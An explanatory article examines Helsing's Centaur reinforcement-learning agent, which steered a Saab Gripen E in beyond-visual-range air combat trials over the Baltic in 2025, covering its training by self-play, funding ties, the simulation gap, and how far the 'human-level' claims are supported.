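# Helsing's Centaur: an AI agent that flew a Gripen E fighter in air combat trials

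## What Centaur is and the kind of combat it was built for

Centaur is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent for air combat from the German defence company Helsing. An AI agent is software that takes in observations and chooses actions. Centaur gets its observations largely from a fighter aircraft's sensors, and it steers the aircraft and advises the pilot on when to fire. On 28 May and 3 June 2025 it steered a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter from the Swedish company Saab, through long-range combat scenarios over the Baltic Sea. A pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025) and Saab (2025) announced the flights on 11 June, and nearly everything outsiders know about the flights comes from these two companies.

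Helsing trained Centaur in simulators, against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides from Saab's head of advanced programmes, describes the full design. In that design, the agent receives the aircraft's own radar and avionics data, a wider picture of the airspace from a radar aircraft, the mission plan, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when force is allowed) and tasks from commanders. It navigates and manoeuvres, engages targets, and communicates with other aircraft. In the 2025 trials, Centaur's part in engaging targets ended with a firing cue, a signal to the pilot to launch, and the missiles were simulated.

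### Combat beyond visual range

Helsing and Saab tested Centaur in beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat, in which the opponents are too far apart to see each other. Pilots depend on radar and other sensors to find the enemy and on long-range missiles to hit it. The Gripen E can carry up to seven long-range Meteor missiles, according to Saab's *Gripen E*. Jennings (2022) reported in *Gripen E fires Meteor missile for first time* that the Meteor has a published speed of more than Mach 4 and a range of more than 100 km.

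An engagement begins with detection. A fighter's radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, but the other aircraft carries a receiver that can also pick up the pulses, often from further away than the radar can detect that aircraft. A fighter that searches with its radar therefore risks giving away its position. To reduce this risk, fighters can leave much of the searching to an airborne early warning aircraft, which carries a large radar, stays well behind the fight and sends them what it finds by data link. Each side had such an aircraft in the Baltic scenario.

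The pilot then has to work out whose aircraft it is. Friendly aircraft answer a coded radio query, but one that doesn't answer is not necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be broken or switched off. Pilots also consider the aircraft's flight path, the characteristics of its radar echo and what controllers tell them. Centaur had little of this work to do in the Baltic scenario, because it faced a single opponent inside a combat area that the planners had fixed in advance.

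Next the fighters close the distance. A missile goes further if the aircraft that launches it is high and fast, so pilots usually climb and accelerate before they fire. Flying closer also brings them nearer to the opponent's missiles.

The contest centres on when to fire, because a target can escape a missile fired from too far away. Suppose a missile flies at a steady 1.2 km per second, roughly Mach 4 at high altitude, and the target flies at 270 metres per second and can reverse course instantly. If the shooter fires from 100 km and the target keeps coming, they meet after 68 seconds and the missile has flown 82 km. If the target turns round at the moment of launch, the chase lasts 108 seconds and the missile has to fly 129 km. From 40 km, the same chase takes 43 seconds and 52 km. A missile with enough energy to fly 110 km would therefore miss the fleeing target if fired from 100 km but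 catch it if fired from 40 km. Real missiles tend to slow down once their motors burn out, which makes the long chase harder, although the Meteor's air-breathing engine reduces this problem.

An early shot is therefore safer for the shooter, who is still far from the opponent's missiles and has room to turn away, but it is easier to evade. A late shot is harder to evade, and inside a certain distance, which pilots call the no-escape zone, turning and running no longer helps the target. But to get that close, the shooter has to come within range of the opponent's missiles. A shooter may also fire early without much hope of a hit, because a target that has to turn away cannot easily attack. This can help the shooter gain time and a better position, but it leaves one missile fewer for later.

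The shooter helps guide its missile after launch, because the missile's own radar is small and finds the target only in the last part of the flight. Until then, the missile flies toward where the target is expected to be, and the launching aircraft sends it corrections as the target moves. Meanwhile, the shooter wants to keep the target within view of its radar, even though it would prefer to leave. A common compromise is to turn as far to one side as the radar allows, which slows the approach without losing track of the opponent.

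Finally, the pilot turns away, because the opponent has probably fired as well and there may be no clear warning of a missile until its radar switches on close by. Turning away and diving forces that missile to fly further and through thicker air. Turning too early leaves the pilot's own missile without corrections, but a pilot who waits too long may not get out of range. If both aircraft survive, one or both may turn back in, and the sequence starts again with fewer missiles and less fuel.

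Saab describes BVR combat as "like playing chess in a supersonic with advanced missiles", according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). As in chess, the outcome depends on the order and timing of moves, and a mistake may take a minute or more to show. Unlike chess players, the two pilots move at the same time, each with an incomplete picture, and neither can be certain whether the other has already fired.

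Saab told journalists that it started with BVR partly because this remains the most critical part of air-to-air combat, and said the air war in Ukraine has shown this. TWZ adds that Sweden's small air force has long looked for technology and tactics that would help it against a large Russian air attack, and that an agent might help a few Gripens sort many incoming threats. Dealing with many threats at once is harder than the duel of the 2025 trials.

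### Why "dogfight" is the wrong word

Within-visual-range (WVR) combat, commonly called dogfighting, requires different skills. The aircraft are at most a few kilometres apart, and each turns hard to aim a gun or short-range missile at the other. Pilots make decisions in seconds. The outcome depends heavily on how tightly the aircraft can turn, how much speed it loses while turning, and how well the pilot withstands the acceleration. The Gripen E carries a different missile for dogfighting, the IRIS-T.

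The best-known earlier flight of an AI system against a crewed fighter was a mock dogfight, or close-range fight, in September 2023. The AI flew the X-62A, an experimental aircraft that the US Air Force had converted from an F-16, against a crewed F-16. That may be why the word "dogfight" has also been applied to Centaur. SOFX's *AI Powered Combat Capabilities Tested on Saab Gripen Jets* calls the flight of 3 June 2025 a "simulated dogfight", although it also describes long-range flight decisions.

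The mistake matters because success in one kind of combat is poor evidence of success in the other. An agent with fast reactions and precise aircraft control could do well in a dogfight and still fire its long-range missiles at the wrong moment. Saab has confirmed that Centaur could be extended to WVR combat, but the 2025 flights did not test it there.

### Who built it and who paid

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021. Reil had earlier founded a games company, and Scherf had been an adviser at the German defence ministry. Helsing began as a software-only business that aimed to add AI to other companies' weapons and sensors. It has since started building its own drones, and at its subsidiary Grob Aircraft it is developing the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet that Centaur is also meant to fly.

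Saab makes the Gripen, along with radar aircraft, submarines and missiles. Its aeronautics business made 69 percent of its 2025 sales in Sweden, where the main buyer of equipment for the armed forces is a state agency, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV in Swedish).

FMV paid for the Centaur flights as part of a Saab effort called Project Beyond, which Saab describes as "fully sponsored" by the agency. The project is part of a wider set of Swedish studies on what should follow the Gripen E. Sweden aims to choose its next combat aircraft, crewed, uncrewed or both, by 2031. Saab executive Peter Nilsson said FMV wanted Saab to bring in technology from companies outside the traditional defence industry (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*). Helsing confirmed the FMV contract in its announcement but did not disclose the sum.

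Saab is also a part-owner of Helsing. In September 2023 it paid €75 million for 5 percent of the company, valuing Helsing at €1.5 billion, and signed a cooperation agreement. The two companies planned to work first on electronic warfare and surveillance, and made no mention of an agent that flies the aircraft. Saab invested again in July 2024, a transaction covered in *Saab investment into Helsing* (2024), a notice from the international law firm Baker McKenzie. Sifted (2025), a European start-up news site, reported that a German company register filing from January 2025 showed Saab as the sixth-largest shareholder, with 5.31 percent, and Saab confirmed the figure.

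Saab's holding in Helsing has probably changed since. On 17 June 2025, six days after the news of the flights, Helsing (2025) announced a €600 million funding round and named Saab among the investors. Saab's accounts for 2025 show that it bought Helsing shares and convertible loans, which a lender can exchange for shares, but they give only totals that include other companies. Saab spent SEK 107 million on shares in three companies and SEK 344 million on convertible loans to two. In July 2026 Helsing raised more money from investors including JPMorganChase and Canada's state pension investor, which may have changed Saab's percentage again.

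Saab's stake of about 5 percent is too small to control Helsing but large enough to matter financially. The June 2025 round valued Helsing at about €12 billion, which made 5 percent worth about €600 million, eight times what Saab had paid for its first 5 percent less than two years before. A successful trial therefore helps Saab both by making the Gripen more attractive to air forces and by supporting the value of its Helsing shares. Helsing has a more direct interest, because Centaur is its product. Both companies are sellers, so an assessment from FMV, the buyer, would carry more weight than their account of the flights, though their interests don't make that account false.

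### From Project Centaur to Project Beyond

The main dates are these:

- 2023: Helsing starts to develop Centaur.
- June 2024: Helsing announces Project Centaur.
- November 2024: Project Beyond has its first public briefing, at the International Fighter Conference.
- January to May 2025: Saab and Helsing prepare Centaur for the Gripen E.
- 28 May and 3 June 2025: Centaur flies.
- September 2025: Helsing unveils the CA-1 Europa.
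- 2026: contests in simulators follow.
- November 2026: Saab reveals that it has flown agents of its own on the Gripen E.

When Helsing (2024) confirmed that Project Centaur existed, it referred to existing aircraft in general and to future European programmes, but did not mention the Gripen. The programmes were "loyal wingmen", which are uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters; FCAS, a joint project of France, Germany and Spain; and GCAP, its counterpart for Britain, Italy and Japan. Scherf justified the investment by saying that Europe needed capable and safe uncrewed systems. The Gripen E, with its pilot on board, let Helsing test in flight an agent that it also intended for uncrewed aircraft.

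Saab had a different purpose. Jennings (2025) reported in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Project Beyond aimed to put AI to use in the near term, without the years or decades that military development usually takes. Nilsson gave the project two goals. The primary goal was to get an AI agent into the Gripen's simulators and then into the air within six months, on an ordinary production aircraft with no special computers. The secondary goal was to find out whether such an agent could beat a human in real BVR combat. Saab and Helsing could therefore say the flights had met the primary goal regardless of who won the engagements.

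The six months cover the work of fitting Centaur to the Gripen, and by then Helsing had been developing the agent for well over a year. Nilsson's slides date the kick-off to 1 January 2025, but Felstead quotes him as telling journalists that the real work began in April, eight weeks before take-off. The integration was quick on either count. Saab credits the Gripen E's design, which separates mission software from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, so engineers can change the mission software without touching the flight software.

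Centaur is no longer the only agent to have flown on the Gripen E. At a briefing on 30 October 2026, Saab disclosed that it had been training its own agents and testing them in the air. Felstead's *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (2026) says it has done so since 2025, while AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) says around two years. Nilsson called these agents ready for operational deployment and said that the Swedish customer might be able to take them into service within "months, or single digits of years". Felstead presents the new programme as moving on from the Centaur experiment, but AIN reports that the two companies are still developing Centaur together. Saab is now Helsing's partner, shareholder and, to some extent, competitor.

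## How Centaur was trained, and what "50 years of experience" means

Helsing trained Centaur by making it fight copies of itself. Sprenger, an editor at Defense News, reported that engineers used a Gripen simulator to prepare the agent for the Baltic flights. Helsing says its reinforcement learning (RL) training system, the "RL-Factory", can give Centaur decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours.

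Centaur's sensor data change constantly in flight, while commanders largely settle the mission plan and rules of engagement before take-off. Because the agent receives the rules as an input, it could in principle fight under different orders without retraining, if its training covered similar orders.

Helsing has not disclosed the structure or size of Centaur's neural network, the reward, the learning algorithm, the computing power, or how its simulators model missiles and sensors. *Physical AI with Helsing* (Class, 2026), a venture investor's account of a talk by Helsing's technology chief, Robert Fink, reports that the finished network is small enough for tiny embedded chips. The research firm Contrary Research quotes co-founder Torsten Reil as saying that training takes "a lot of compute", but gives no figure. When Helsing announced the project in 2024, it said it was combining reinforcement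 learning with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, then adapted to many tasks. Its current product page, *Autonomous air dominance*, mentions only reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as its own speed and height and the radar track of an opponent, and chooses an action, such as a turn, a climb or a firing cue. The simulator then calculates what happens next and returns a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Centaur's policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

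The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over many engagements, which vary with chance and the opponent's behaviour. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of γ matters a great deal in BVR combat, where a decision may take minutes to produce a result. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for such combat in which the agent makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, or 300 in two minutes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives two minutes later counts for only 0.05 when the agent decides; with γ = 0.999, it counts for 0.74. An agent with the lower value would largely ignore a hit that far in the future and pursue earlier rewards.

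The training software improves the policy by running many engagements and comparing the rewards that followed each action with the rewards it had predicted. It then changes the weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. One widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the policy can shift in each round, so that a few lucky engagements don't undo what the agent has already learned. Helsing's 2026 job advert for an *AI Research Engineer* lists PPO among the techniques applicants should know, but the advert is for work on the CA-1 Europa and doesn't establish which algorithm trained the agent that flew in 2025.

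Developers also have to decide what to reward. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) lists the rewards used in simulated close combat with guns, though its method is not Helsing's. An agent being trained to attack lost 5 points for crashing or being shot down and 0.1 for each shot. It gained 1 to 10 points for destroying the opponent, with the most for an attack from directly behind, and up to 0.05 points at every step for being in a good position.

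An agent can earn that last reward every hundredth of a second, so two seconds in a perfect position are worth 10 points before discounting, as much as the best possible kill. An agent might therefore sit behind an opponent for a while instead of shooting. In BVR combat, how much risk an agent takes would depend largely on the balance between the reward for a hit and the penalty for losing the aircraft. Helsing has not published that balance for Centaur.

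### Self-play and the pool of earlier opponents

In self-play the agent's opponents improve along with it, so it always has someone of about its own strength to fight. The danger is that training goes round in circles. Suppose two aircraft carry one missile each, and each side picks one of three habits before the fight:

- Always fire early: launch from long range and keep flying in.
- Turn away, then fire: run until an early missile would have used up its energy, then turn back and shoot.
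- Press in: fly straight at the opponent and shoot only at close range.

"Always fire early" loses to "turn away, then fire", because it wastes its only missile. "Turn away, then fire" loses to "press in", because the opponent gets close during the two turns and shoots first. "Press in" loses to "always fire early", because it flies straight into the early missile.

Suppose the agent trains only against the latest version of itself. If it starts by always firing early, it learns to turn away, then to press in, and after three rounds it is firing early again. Each version loses to the one two places before it, but the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats the one immediately before.

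Training against a pool of earlier opponents breaks the circle. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and half the pool fires early, 30 percent turns away and 20 percent presses in, then firing early scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, turning away scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and pressing in scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The agent learns to turn away, and copies of that version join the pool. As their share grows, pressing in scores better. Over many rounds the three shares approach one third each, at which point no single habit scores above zero. No opponent can beat, on average, an agent that chooses among the three at random with equal chances.

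In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) used such a pool to train small racing drones. The researchers saved a version of the learning agent every 100 training rounds. In 75 percent of cases, they drew its opponents from these earlier versions, favoring recent ones. Otherwise the opponents came from a fixed group of 20 policies trained in other ways, including some that flew as fast as possible without reacting to other drones.

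The researchers then compared training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Agents that had trained only against their own earlier versions completed about 80 percent of the race distance on average, and agents that had also trained against the fixed group did better. Drones that had trained together, each with its own policy, avoided one another almost perfectly. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60 percent, because the drones had adapted to particular partners and had not learned to avoid collisions in general.

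Selmonaj and colleagues also trained their agents against mixed opponents in the final stage. The agents first faced an aircraft that flew to random points, then one that attacked, then copies of themselves, and finally opponents that used a randomly chosen policy for attacking, gaining position or defending.

A pool of opponents isn't always necessary, though. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid trained an agent without one for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players. Helsing's job advert asks for knowledge of population-based training, which uses many agents at once, but the company has not said whether Centaur's opponents in 2025 included earlier versions of itself. If they did not, Centaur could have a weakness that its latest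 copies never exploited.

### The arithmetic of 50 pilot years

Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, told journalists in June 2025 that the agent in the Gripen had flown for about 50 "pilot years" and that this had taken "only a few hours", Felstead reported. He did not say how many flying hours make a pilot year. It could mean the 200 hours a fighter pilot might fly in a year, or all 8,760 hours in a year, which would make the total more than 40 times larger.

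The table divides the 50 years of experience by the 24 hours given in Helsing's press release. The last column uses the speed of BVR Sim, which ran a duel at 104 times real time as a single process on a desktop computer. That column counts the hours of only one of the two aircraft in the duel.

| Meaning of a pilot year | Simulated hours in 50 years | Simulated hours per real hour | Copies of BVR Sim needed |
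|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flying hours | 10,000 | about 417 | about 4 |
| 8,760 hours, around the clock | 438,000 | 18,250 | about 175 |

Either rate is possible if many simulations run at once. The real number of copies would probably be higher, because Sun and Tan measured their simulator with scripted opponents and no learning. A detailed Gripen simulator is also likely to be slower. A company with a data centre could still run that many, and there is little reason to doubt that Helsing simulated this much flying.

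Other figures from Helsing suggest that the 50 years are counted around the clock. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) gives a total of more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, which is 57 years around the clock but 2,500 years at 200 hours a year. At a press day in July 2025, covered in Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), Helsing's head of air, Stephanie Lingemann, said an AI pilot could reach one million flight hours in 72 hours. The news site ZME Science attributes that figure to Centaur. That is about 13,900 simulated hours per hour, which is close to the second row of the table and far from the first. At that rate, however, simulating the 438,000 hours in 50 years would take about 32 hours, which is longer than "a few".

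If a pilot year does mean 8,760 hours, "50 years" is a poor comparison with a human career. Lingemann said experienced pilots retire with around 5,000 flight hours, so the 438,000 hours in those 50 years would be about 88 careers.

GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Helsing's website said in June 2025 that Centaur had flown more than 500,000 hours to match human performance. By Helsing's own figures, the agent needed about 100 times a pilot's career hours to reach what the company considers human level. That total reflects the agent's slow learning as much as its knowledge. People start with a general understanding of the world and have instructors who explain their mistakes, while a reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover most things by trial and error.

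Training hours also aren't directly comparable across tasks. The racing drones trained for 200 million steps. If each step lasted a fiftieth of a second, as in the real races, that is about 1,100 hours of flight, or roughly 1/400 of Centaur's 438,000. That was enough to beat a champion because a short race on a known track is a much narrower problem than air combat.

Above all, a count of hours leaves out what happened in them. An agent that repeated the same duel for half a million hours, with the same missile and weather, would learn much less than one might expect from the total. If the training varied all of these, its hours could be far more useful than a human pilot's, since pilots spend many of theirs flying to and from the practice area. To judge Centaur's experience, an outsider would need to know which situations the simulator included and how closely they matched reality.

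### From the simulator to a real aircraft

The simulation gap is the difference between the simulator and the real aircraft, sensors, weapons and opponents. An agent can perform perfectly in training but fail in the air because it has learned something true only in the simulator.

A missile's range is a simple example. In the simplified chase described earlier, the missile has to fly 1.29 times its launch distance from the target. If the simulated missile can fly 130 km, the agent learns that it can catch a fleeing target from about 101 km. But if the real missile can fly only 110 km, the true limit is about 85 km, and many of the agent's shots will fall short. Self-play would not reveal the mistake, since both sides use the same wrong missile.

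Differences between aircraft can cause similar trouble. Sun and Tan trained a policy on a simulated F-16, then had it fly a simulated F-22 in 960 duels against a scripted opponent. The policy chose heading, altitude, speed and when to fire, while a separate controller moved the control surfaces. The policy won 80 percent of the duels with a controller tuned for the F-22 but none with the F-16's controller settings, although its tactics were the same. The Gripen has its own flight-control software, and Saab's Johan Segertoft said that Centaur communicates with it. Such software can spare an agent from learning every detail of how the aircraft responds, but the response must still be close to what the agent met in training.

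Developers can narrow the gap by making the simulator more accurate. In the talk that Class recounts, Fink described a series of simulators. Centaur first learns the physics of flight from unclassified models, then trains with simplified missiles. Engineers make the last adjustments in classified facilities, where they can bring data in but not take it out. This order saves money because most of the learning happens where simulation is cheap, but it also means that outsiders cannot check the stage that matters most for realism.

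Another method is to vary the simulator so that the agent cannot rely on any one version of it. Geles and colleagues changed their simulated drones' thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10 percent and their mass by up to 5 percent, and delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds. In the missile example, training with ranges from 100 to 130 km would push the agent to leave a margin by firing from closer in. The drawback is that this also brings the agent closer to the opponent's missiles.

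In September 2026 Fink said that Centaur now also trains in synthetic environments, according to *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Users enter settings such as terrain, time of day and visibility, and a generative AI system produces the surroundings. Fink said the simulation therefore no longer depends on real military recordings of the ground, enemy aircraft, weather and wind, and that decades of training now take minutes or hours.

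This should help with variety, and it removes a bottleneck, because military recordings are scarce and often secret. It helps less with accuracy, because if nobody outside the enemy's air force knows how a fighter's radar behaves in war, every generated version of that fighter may be wrong. Class makes a related point about Helsing's electronic warfare work, which relies mostly on simulation because there are no recordings of radars in their wartime modes. Terrain and visibility also matter less in a long-range radar duel than for a drone that finds its targets with a camera.

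The drone races are good evidence that self-play can carry over to real machines. Geles and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation and flew it on real 220-gram drones without further training, at up to 22 metres per second. In five one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the agent finished every time. Schaepper completed 53 percent of the distance on average and crashed more often as he tried to catch up. The agent's best time was 16.3 seconds, against 17.1 for Schaepper. When he raced three agents at once, they completed 92 percent of the distance on average and he completed 58 percent.

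The researchers had advantages that Helsing lacks. They could measure their own drones closely, and every competitor flew the same model. They raced indoors, where 42 cameras tracked the drones and sent each agent the other drones' positions and speeds up to 400 times a second. In BVR combat, the opponent flies a different aircraft, tries to stay hidden, may jam the radar, and carries missiles whose true range is secret.

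## What the trials showed about "control" and "human-level" performance

Saab and Helsing made three Baltic flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 to test whether Centaur's training would carry over to a real aircraft with real sensors. On the last flight, Saab set Centaur against a human pilot in a Gripen D, an older two-seat model, in a series of long-range engagements, so that flight gives the most evidence of how well the agent fights.

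### The three flights

Army Recognition puts two flights on 28 May and the third on 3 June, which fits the two dates Helsing gives. However, the defence news site Shephard reports in *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) that the first two took place in a simulator. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Saab announced three flights with Centaur in a Gripen E, and Jennings quotes Saab's Peter Nilsson as saying that the aircraft took off with the agent on board on 28 May. The mistake may have arisen because Centaur fought a simulated opponent on the first two flights. Saab stresses that it faced a "real" Gripen D on the third, which suggests that the earlier opponents may not have been real aircraft.

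On 3 June the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle at which the aircraft approached each other. Two fighters flying straight at each other, each at 270 metres per second, meet after about three minutes if they start 100 km apart, or about a minute and a half if they start 50 km apart. The shorter start leaves little time to climb and accelerate before the first shot. An agent that had learned only one good opening would do badly when the distance changed.

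TWZ reports that in some runs the team also switched off command-and-control data, the target information and tasking that a fighter receives from outside, in this case from a radar aircraft. Without it, Centaur had to rely on what the Gripen E could detect for itself. Saab has not published how much worse the agent did without this data, which would be useful to know because an enemy would try to jam the data link in war.

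Saab says that Centaur used live sensor data to track the Gripen D. This is the best public evidence that the agent could handle real radar data, in which tracks can be late, inaccurate or missing. The missiles were simulated, and a computer model determined whether each shot would have hit, so the trial tested them much less well. If Centaur trained with the same model, the trial would not have revealed any errors in it, and the agent would have been better adapted to the simulated missile than its human opponent was.

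Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and astronaut who is Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with Centaur in the Gripen E. Army Recognition reports that he found the agent predictable. It used the aircraft's full range of permitted speeds and manoeuvres without exceeding the limits or causing disconnects. Wandt also said it sometimes feinted, acting as if it had fired a missile before turning back to attack.

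A feint makes sense in beyond-visual-range combat because it may make the opponent turn away without using a missile. Reinforcement learning can produce feints that nobody programmed if they lead to more reward. Still, the account of feinting is one pilot's impression, and he is an executive of the company that sells the aircraft.

### How the Gripen E separates flying from fighting

A fighter's flight-critical software moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable, and a fault in it can cause a crash within seconds. Mission software handles tasks such as radar, navigation and the pilot's displays. If the two are closely linked, engineers who change the mission software must show again that the aircraft is safe to fly. Donald (2025) reports in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* that the Gripen E keeps the two separate, so Saab can add mission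 software without this slow, expensive testing.

Nilsson's slides show applications for navigation, radar and displays running on a common software platform, which runs on several computers. The applications do not depend on particular hardware, so Saab can add or replace an application without rebuilding the rest. Saab put Centaur directly into this system. *Saab achieves a first* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Johan Segertoft, who heads the Gripen business, contrasted this with putting Helsing's software "in a stand-alone computer hidden away in the aircraft".

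Saab has not published the form of Centaur's commands to the flight-control system, but the agent presumably commands a manoeuvre and the flight-control software calculates how to move the control surfaces. In that case, Saab's software was partly responsible for keeping Centaur within the aircraft's limits. It would not protect against bad tactics, because an agent can stay within those limits and still fly into the path of a missile or another aircraft.

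The sources give different dates for the start of the work, mostly because they count from different events. Nilsson's slides divide the preparation into three phases:

- 1 January to 15 March: "learning to fly".
- 15 March to 9 May: compiling the software and integrating it into the aircraft.
- 9 May to 28 May: testing and obtaining a permit to fly.

Army Recognition reports that integration began in March and that the first flight followed eight weeks later. That timing can't be right, because eight weeks from mid-March ends around 10 May, but eight weeks does match the length of the integration phase. Nilsson dates the start of the "real work" to April, which leaves a difference of two or three weeks. This hardly affects the total of 147 days from kick-off to first flight.

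Helsing claims that the project took "less than six months from conception to live flights." Nilsson told journalists that the teams first met in 2024 and began thinking about the integration that autumn, so the claim is accurate only if counted from the project's start in January.

During the preparation, Helsing delivered a new version of Centaur every week. Each took three to four days to train and gained about 30 years of simulated experience, according to the slides. Saab tested each version in an environment such as the Gripen simulator and reported its findings to Helsing, which then trained the next one. This routine may be as important as the aircraft's design, since it let the companies find many mistakes before anyone flew.

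### What "in control" meant

Helsing says that the pilot switched Centaur on and that the agent then had "full machine control" to carry out combat manoeuvres. Shephard instead describes a pilot following the agent's commands, which would mean that Centaur only advised while the human flew. Helsing and Saab both say that the aircraft handed control to the agent, and their account is more likely to be right. The pilot did have to act on one kind of message from Centaur, the firing cue.

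The table shows how the people and systems involved divided the work.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the combat area and starting positions | The trial team |
| Switching the agent on | The pilot |
| Choosing and commanding manoeuvres | Centaur |
| Moving the control surfaces | The Gripen's flight-control software |
| Judging when to fire | Centaur, which cued the pilot |
| Firing the simulated missile | The pilot |
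| Ending the agent's control | The pilot, at any time |

Centaur was "in control" of the steering during an engagement, since it decided where the aircraft went without needing a human to approve each turn. But people decided where the fight would take place, who the opponent was and when the agent's part began and ended, so the term does not describe the whole mission well.

The safety pilot also makes the flights harder to interpret, because a flight without an accident proves little if the pilot had to prevent one. Developers of self-driving cars often count human takeovers for the same reason. Wandt's comment about disconnects suggests that his own flight went smoothly, but neither company has published how often pilots took back control, or why.

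### Was Centaur "human-level"?

Calling an agent human-level requires specifying which people it matches, at what task and by what measure. In Helsing's announcement, Antoine Bordes said that Centaur offers "human-level capabilities to control aircraft during high complexity missions". This could mean that it handles the aircraft as well as a pilot does, or that it fights as well as one. The first is much easier to show, and Wandt's account gives it some support. But most readers will understand the phrase as a claim about fighting.

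There is little public evidence of how well Centaur fought. Reuters' *Saab and Helsing pit AI-piloted warplane against real fighter pilot* (2025) called the trial inconclusive on who had performed better. In slides four months later, Nilsson answered the question "Who won?" with "50/50…in May".

That may be a count of wins, or it may just mean that the two sides were about equal. The date is also odd, since the flight against the real Gripen D took place in June. Nilsson may have used "May" loosely for the whole trial, or meant the earlier flights or the simulator.

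Even if it is a count, how informative it is depends on the number of engagements, which Saab has not disclosed. If Centaur won two out of four, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent, based on a 95 percent confidence interval. Ten wins out of 20 would narrow the range to between 27 and 73 percent, and 50 out of 100 to between 40 and 60 percent. A fighter can fly only a limited number of engagements per flight, so the number on 3 June was probably closer to ten than to a hundred. With ten engagements, an agent clearly worse or clearly better than the pilot could still get an even score.

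The results also depend on the test conditions. The Gripen E has a newer radar than the Gripen D, which would favour Centaur unless the team compensated for it. Saab has not said how experienced the opposing pilot was, whether the pilot had practised against the agent, or what the pilot knew about how it tended to fly. A pilot facing an opponent for the first time may lose to tactics that would fail a week later. However, the pilot could learn between engagements, whereas an agent of this kind normally stays the same until its developers retrain it.

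Wandt's best-known remark left open whether a pilot or an AI-supported fighter would win a dogfight, though some reports make it sound stronger. Reuters reports that he said it was "not a given who will win" and that a pilot had to perform well. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* gives a less complete version, that it was no longer a given that the pilot would win. The trial did not involve a dogfight.

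Wandt's prediction was bolder. He said some pilots still had a chance but that this would "change fast", because people would struggle to keep up whenever they had to retrain for a new weapon or new tactics. That is a good argument about the speed of learning, since Helsing can train a new version in days and an air force cannot retrain its pilots that quickly. But the new version will only be better if the simulator represents the new weapon correctly.

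By October 2025 Centaur had "150 years of more training", according to Nilsson's slides, which had two question marks where the new result would go. At the earlier rate of 30 years a week, that training would have taken about five weeks. This shows how quickly the agent could be trained further, but not how much it improved.

The evidence supports the claim that, in a one-on-one duel under fixed rules, Centaur was good enough that a Gripen pilot could not count on winning. That is impressive for an agent on its first flights, but it falls well short of showing that Centaur can do a fighter pilot's job, which includes working with other aircraft, identifying unknown ones and dealing with several threats at once.

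### The simulator contests of September 2026

In September 2026 Helsing staged a more one-sided contest in Munich for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Two pilots fought Centaur in a simulator and lost several times, as *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* reports. One was a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot, and the other had flown for the Mexican air force. Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (2026) carries the same agency story, and its summary says that the simulated aircraft was Helsing's uncrewed jet. (The copy on the aviation site aero.de gives the minister's surname wrongly.)

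The wins are some evidence that self-play did not leave Centaur with an obvious weakness against people, since two experienced pilots would probably have found one in several fights.

The simulator results are much weaker evidence about real combat. Centaur learned to fight in simulators, and the contest also took place in one, without the surprises of a real radar or missile. The pilots may have had little time to get used to the simulator, and neither was still in military service. Helsing also chose the occasion, a demonstration for a politician. "Several" losses could mean three out of three or three out of ten, and the agency story does not say whether the pilots won any fights or whether the fights took place at long or short range.

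Centaur has very probably improved since the "50/50" of 2025, given how much more it has trained. But the aircraft, the opponents and the setting were all different in these wins, so we can't tell from the two results how much it has improved or whether it has overtaken human pilots. A convincing test would pit it against serving fighter pilots who had time to study it, with the number of engagements fixed in advance and an umpire from outside the company.

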